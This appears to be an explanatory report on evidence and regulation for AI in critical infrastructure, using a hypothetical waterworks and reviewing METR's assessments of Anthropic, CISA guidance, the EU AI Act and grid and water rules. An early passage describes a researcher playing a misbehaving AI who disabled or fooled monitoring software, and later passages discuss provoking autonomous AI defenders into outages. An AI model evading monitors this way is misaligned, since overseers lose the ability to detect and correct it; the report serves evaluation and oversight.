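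If the risk is low because the safeguards are good, it may stay low when a more capable model arrives, but if it is low because today's models can't do much harm, the next model could raise it. Similarly, "nobody has ever overdosed our water" might be true because the dose cap works or because no capable attacker has tried.

Examples that Anthropic left out of the public report also led METR's reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful outsider who read only the public report would have trusted the monitoring too much.

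Jurkovic and colleagues describe the October review as "relatively lightweight" and based solely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

A reviewer can learn more by trying to defeat the safeguard. In METR (2026), a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the monitoring software with modest effort. But METR thinks the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, and it concluded that current models would find it very hard to do what the researcher did. Reporting only the researcher's success, or only METR's conclusion about current models, would give readers opposite impressions of the monitors.

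Reviewers can also challenge a developer's published conclusions. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers Anthropic's February 2026 report, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk. METR (2026) then published an updated review alongside the original because it expected Anthropic to change its public report. For the August report, METR had extensive private data on the same subject. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

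METR had more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but it reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of what it was and wasn't able to discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so readers would especially want to judge it themselves, but they have to rely on METR's judgement.

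Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that outside evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, because people who see only a verdict can't tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. She also doubts that checking a company's structured claims is the best use of evaluators while the science is so immature, and would prefer them to form and test their own hypotheses. That objection is stronger for claims about an AI's hidden aims than for claims about a chlorine pump, whose physics nobody disputes, but it still applies to the part of the waterworks' case that rests on testers failing to find a way in.

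An operator has good reasons to keep its network map and passwords private. It could still give its reviewer the terms METR had in November, when METR was free to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. The waterworks could publish its claim, the testers' starting access, the time they spent, every failure they found, and the reviewer's list of what the waterworks left out.

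## What proof do governments and regulators ask for?

The waterworks can choose its own reviewer and decide what to publish unless a law requires otherwise, and as of December 2026 few laws do. The most detailed advice on AI in control systems is voluntary, and the EU's main duties for AI in infrastructure don't apply until December 2027. North America's binding grid standards cover computers in general and don't single out AI.

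### The December 2025 guidance

The guidance that CISA and its partners published in December 2025 is the closest thing to a shared international position on AI in operational technology. It sets out four principles:

1. **Understand AI.** Operators should learn how AI can fail in a plant, agree with vendors who is responsible for what, and train staff so that they keep their manual skills.
2. **Consider whether the plant needs it.** Operators should first check whether an established technology would do the job, then examine the risks from data, vendors and integration.
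3. **Establish governance and assurance.** Senior leaders should commit to clear rules and regular audits, and engineers should test the AI outside the live plant first.
4. **Build in oversight and failsafes.** Staff should monitor the AI, know how to bypass or replace it, and include its failures in their emergency plans.

CISA illustrates the second principle with a fictional company that wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The company's targets include 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs. Its safety and security requirements include encrypted data, access logs and "rare" false alarms. An auditor could check the downtime and cost targets, but the example gives no number for false alarms and includes no test against an attacker.

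The agencies are unusually blunt about language models, which they say "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in operational technology because the models can produce plausible but false information. The waterworks' language model could still explain a dose to staff. The dosing model is a different kind of AI, but CISA also advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop. This advice doesn't forbid such control, so an operator could follow it and still give the dosing model some independence.

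CISA also wants operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, for example when the AI's outputs fall below a required level of performance or safety. Operators choose the numbers themselves. The waterworks might return to its fixed dose whenever the two chlorine sensors differ by 0.3 milligrams per litre, or when the control server rejects an AI command. A precise threshold is useful as evidence because a tester can cross it on purpose and check whether the waterworks returns to the fixed dose.

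The guidance recommends regular red teaming, but it doesn't specify what access testers should start with, how long they should try or what counts as a pass. The agencies state that the guidance is voluntary and imposes no requirements, so nobody checks the results. The same is true of the CI Fortify guides on isolation and recovery.

A regulator who wanted to make the guidance binding would have trouble finding a standard to enforce. CISA notes that international technical standards for AI mostly suit office IT, that auditors may struggle to trace an AI's decisions, and that AI may not meet the safety certifications that plants require.

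### NIST's planned profile

NIST may eventually fill some of this gap. In April, Sheh and Stanley (2026) announced in *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* that NIST would adapt its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework to critical infrastructure. This profile should help operators turn a general wish for trustworthy AI into requirements they can give suppliers.

Its planned topics include resistance to attack at every stage of an AI's life, predictable behaviour, fail-safe operation and rigorous testing. One of the more specific examples is a plant-monitoring system that engineers have hardened against hostile inputs, and that detects when conditions move outside the range in which they verified it. That would be a good requirement for the waterworks' monitor, which might otherwise give confident answers about water unlike any in its training data.

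Sheh and Stanley wrote their two-page concept note to invite contributions, and it contains no tests or pass marks. They also ask readers to report where existing guidance is contradictory or ambiguous. An operator can use the note as a checklist of topics, but nobody could check a supplier's claim to comply with it.

### Which infrastructure AI the EU treats as high-risk

The EU's 2024 AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include AI used as a safety component in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law moved the date to 2 December 2027 for these systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The amending law, *Regulation (EU)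 2026/1744* (2026), cites late technical standards and delays in setting up the national bodies that will check compliance.

*Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, explains the European Commission's draft guidelines on which systems qualify as high-risk. The AI must be intended as a safety component and must help run one of the listed services. The organisation using it must also have been designated a "critical entity" by its government under a separate EU directive. The same AI could therefore be high-risk at a large city's waterworks and unregulated at a small town's. A designated operator can keep its status secret from the vendor and demand high-risk compliance in its purchasing documents. An undesignated operator could put the same demand in a contract.

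The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples, shows how narrow the category is. The category includes AI that senses pressure in a drinking-water system and AI that adjusts traffic lights to the traffic. It excludes demand forecasting and predictive maintenance on a gas pipeline with independent safety systems. It also excludes AI that only monitors a grid's networks for cyberattacks, although an operator under attack may depend on it heavily.

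Operators would have difficulty predicting whether some AI products for the grid count as high-risk. The European Commission treats AI that detects anomalies in grid data as high-risk if it supports decisions about grid stability or shutdowns, but not if it flags the anomalies for a person to check. The Commission also excludes a system that forecasts grid imbalances because the link to harm is indirect, though it acknowledges that the system's errors could affect grid stability.

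The waterworks' dosing model is a borderline case. The draft guidelines exclude optimisers, and the vendor would probably describe the model as one. But under the July amendment, AI counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, even if the vendor sells it for optimisation. With the original pump, a faulty model could raise chlorine to 10 milligrams per litre, so the model would probably count as a safety component. With the smaller pump, the flow switch and the float switch, the vendor could argue that no failure of the AI endangers anyone. That outcome would be sensible, because the hardware protects people better than documentation does, but no court has tested the argument. The Commission also consulted on its draft before the amendment became law, so the final guidelines may treat such cases differently.

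### The evidence that the AI Act requires

For a high-risk system, most duties fall on the provider, usually the vendor, and a few fall on the operator. The July amendment did not change the main technical duties.

The AI must log events automatically throughout its life, and the operator must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. The malicious code in SolarWinds' software went undiscovered for longer than that, so an operator that kept logs only for the minimum period could delete the records of a break-in before discovering it.

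**Human oversight.** The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, resist automation bias, override its output and bring it to a safe stop. The Act sets no time limit for any of this, so a 130-minute override at the waterworks might look adequate on paper but would come too late.

Under the Act's robustness and cybersecurity requirements, the system must resist attempts by outsiders to alter its behaviour or outputs. Where appropriate, the vendor must take measures against data poisoning, tampered models and inputs designed to cause mistakes. This is the clearest legal demand for protection against attacks on infrastructure AI, but the Act doesn't specify how skilled an attacker or how long an attack the system must withstand.

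Before selling the system, the vendor must also test it against metrics and probability thresholds chosen in advance. Such thresholds suit accidental errors better than deliberate attacks.

The vendor keeps a technical file that includes signed and dated test reports. The operator receives instructions that include the level of robustness and cybersecurity for which the vendor tested the system, but doesn't automatically receive the file. For infrastructure AI of this kind, the vendor assesses its own compliance, with no outside examiner before the sale. Authorities can demand the documents later, and the vendor must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning of it.

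Systems already in use on 2 December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly, according to McCann FitzGerald, although those used by public authorities must comply by August 2030. If a vendor's monthly retraining of its model doesn't count as a significant change, an operator could run an old product for years without being entitled to this evidence.

### Two other EU laws

The NIS2 directive comes closer to requiring evidence from the operator itself. It covers essential services such as energy, transport and drinking water, mostly at medium-sized and large organisations, and EU countries apply it through their own laws. Operators must have a way to assess whether their security measures work. Authorities can inspect the most important operators, order independent audits, and demand the results and the evidence behind them. An authority could use these powers to ask for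 a simulated attack on a plant's AI, but the directive doesn't require one, whereas the EU's rules for some financial firms do require simulated attacks.

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to manufacturers of products with digital parts, which include many PLCs and control programs. From December 2027 they must assess the security of each product, test it regularly and keep a bill of materials. Under the European Union's July amendment, an AI system that meets this law's security requirements also counts as meeting the AI Act's, so vendors don't have to do the same work twice. The operator should still ask whether the assessment covered poisoned data and false sensor readings, or only ordinary software flaws.

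### Grid standards and American water law

North American power companies face stricter testing rules. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid, and a federal commission approves and enforces them in the United States. Regional bodies audit the companies, and fines can exceed $1 million a day for each violation.

The cybersecurity standards cover equipment whose failure or misuse could harm the grid within 15 minutes. They would probably cover a model that directs power stations in real time, but might not cover one that forecasts tomorrow's demand, even if staff rely on both equally.

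The largest control centres must assess their weaknesses at least every 15 months, which they can do on paper. At least every three years they must actively probe a test system or, with care, the live one. They must also rehearse recovery in a realistic environment every three years. The assessments and probes check for open connections, forgotten accounts and other weaknesses. They don't have to involve an attacker who adapts, and they include no specific test for a poisoned model.

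An older rule, on losing a control centre, is a better model for AI. It requires a company to be able to switch to its backup within two hours. Once a year the company must make the switch, record how long it took and run on the backup for at least two hours. A regulator could write almost the same rule for AI, requiring the company to switch the AI off, time the changeover and run the plant without it. The standards also require certified people in the control room's real-time positions, so an AI can assist them but can't replace them.

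American water utilities have much lighter duties. Under a 2018 law, systems that serve more than 3,300 people must assess their risks, including those to their computers, and write an emergency plan. Every five years they certify to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that they have done so, but they don't have to send it the assessment. Braham, the small Minnesota city that lost its water plant in July, is below the threshold. In 2023 the EPA told states to include cybersecurity in their routine inspections of water systems, but withdrew the instruction after several states and water associations challenged it in court.

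### New York's inventory

New York, unlike the EU, asks simple questions about nearly all AI. On 17 September 2026, its Public Service Commission gave electric, gas and water utilities until 16 November to list every use of AI in their operations and disclose their policies and procedures for it. The order's definition of AI covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. It would therefore include the demand forecasts that the EU leaves out.

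The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) adds that the reports are semi-annual and must state the type of model, such as classical machine learning or generative AI. This schedule is slow for software, since a vendor that retrains monthly could replace a model about six times between reports.

The Commission plans to judge the policies for "adequacy and robustness" against commonly accepted frameworks for governing AI. This may give NIST's voluntary framework some indirect force in New York. But a written policy doesn't show that a safeguard works, and neither account of the order mentions a test. The inventory is still useful because a regulator needs to know where AI is in use to decide what to test.

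Officials in neighbouring Connecticut want more detail. In October, the state's attorney general and consumer counsel asked its utility regulator to make companies report each AI system's objectives and level of human oversight, according to Greenwich Free Press' *AG Tong and Consumer Counsel Coleman Petition PURA for Probe*. They also want a review of the companies' cybersecurity protections and past breaches. A regulator could judge the danger better from the level of oversight than from the type of model, but the request is still only a petition.

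### The requirements compared

| Rule or guidance | Status in December 2026 | Evidence | Who checks it | Attack conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 guidance | Voluntary | Inventory, logs, test and red-team results | Nobody | Recommended, with no defined attacker |
| NIST profile | Planned | None yet | Nobody | A planned topic |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Apply from 2 December 2027 | Technical file, signed test reports, logs | The vendor, then authorities if they ask | Must resist attack; no defined attacker |
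| NIS2 | Binding through national laws | Proof that security measures work | National authorities and auditors | Depends on the audit |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Main duties from December 2027 | Security assessment, regular tests, bill of materials | The manufacturer; outside bodies for some products | Security tests; no defined attacker |
| North American grid standards | Binding | Searches for weaknesses, recovery exercises, timed backup test | Regional auditors | Known weaknesses, no adaptive attacker |
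| US water law | Binding above 3,300 people | Certificate that an assessment exists | EPA receives the certificate | No test |
| New York order | Binding | AI inventory and policies | Public Service Commission | No test reported |

None of these requires testers to take over an operator's AI and try to cause physical harm with it, so an operator could comply with every binding rule in the table without learning whether the chlorine limit would hold under attack.

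Another gap is that no rule here requires an operator to show that staff can contain a misbehaving AI before the process becomes unsafe. Only the grid standards require a timed changeover, and that is between control centres. The time staff need to contain the AI would be simple to report and compare with the time to harm.

The rules also divide the evidence between organisations. A European vendor may hold the test reports while the operator holds the logs and knows the plant's limits. Neither set of documents would show the dangerous combination of a strong chlorine delivery and a slow flow, because the vendor tests the model but the operator buys the chlorine.

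### How much authority should AI have?

None of the binding rules caps how much authority AI can have in a plant, but regulators mostly favour caution. CISA warns that when AI directly influences equipment, a problem can escalate before staff notice it. New York's regulators worry about a "growing dependency" on systems that can hallucinate, suffer cyberattacks or fail in unfamiliar conditions. Connecticut's petition cites recent California wildfires that grew ten times bigger than a utility's AI had forecast. That AI only gave advice, so keeping people in charge doesn't remove the risk of bad predictions.

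The case for giving AI more authority is mainly about speed, in defence as well as in balancing a grid. A defender who waits for a manager at three in the morning may lose the plant's control server before anyone answers the phone. Sheh and Stanley's first example of useful AI in infrastructure is an agent that responds to cyberattacks by itself, with guardrails that engineers have tested and verified. Even the cautious December 2025 guidance lists autonomous defence of office and plant systems among AI's possible uses.

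An autonomous defender is also an attractive target. If it can disconnect machines, an attacker may be able to provoke it into causing an outage, or steal its account and disconnect them directly. Staff also have less time to stop a mistake when the defender acts faster.

People disagree much less about this when they discuss particular actions. At the waterworks, an AI defender could safely be allowed to switch the dosing pump to its fixed dose, just as an ordinary alarm could. Letting it shut off the pumps that fill the tower is more dangerous, and letting it rewrite PLC programs would give an intruder the ability that the other safeguards are meant to deny. A grid operator has fewer harmless actions available, so the disagreement remains there. Testing the guardrails under attack would do more to settle it than a general rule about human oversight.

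Small operators, by contrast, object that they can't afford the proof. Suppose two specialists each charge $2,000 a day for the 20-day attack on the waterworks' dose limit. The test would cost $80,000, or about 11 cents per cubic metre of the plant's yearly water supply. At a plant treating 260,000 cubic metres a day, the capacity of K-water's Hwaseong plant, the same test would cost less than a tenth of a cent per cubic metre.

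Lawmakers have mostly responded with exemptions. The EU lets small AI vendors file simpler technical documents, and its high-risk rules don't cover undesignated operators. American water law exempts the smallest systems. These exemptions save money but don't make the plants safer, and the July attackers had no reason to avoid towns below the threshold.

A rule could instead base the proof it requires on what the AI can do. A small plant whose AI only forecasts demand would need little proof. A plant whose AI sets the chlorine dose could pay for a full attack test, or it could fit hardware that caps the dose, such as a smaller pump, and show that the cap works. Two people can test the pump in an afternoon by running it at full speed into a measuring vessel, which even Braham's public works department could manage.
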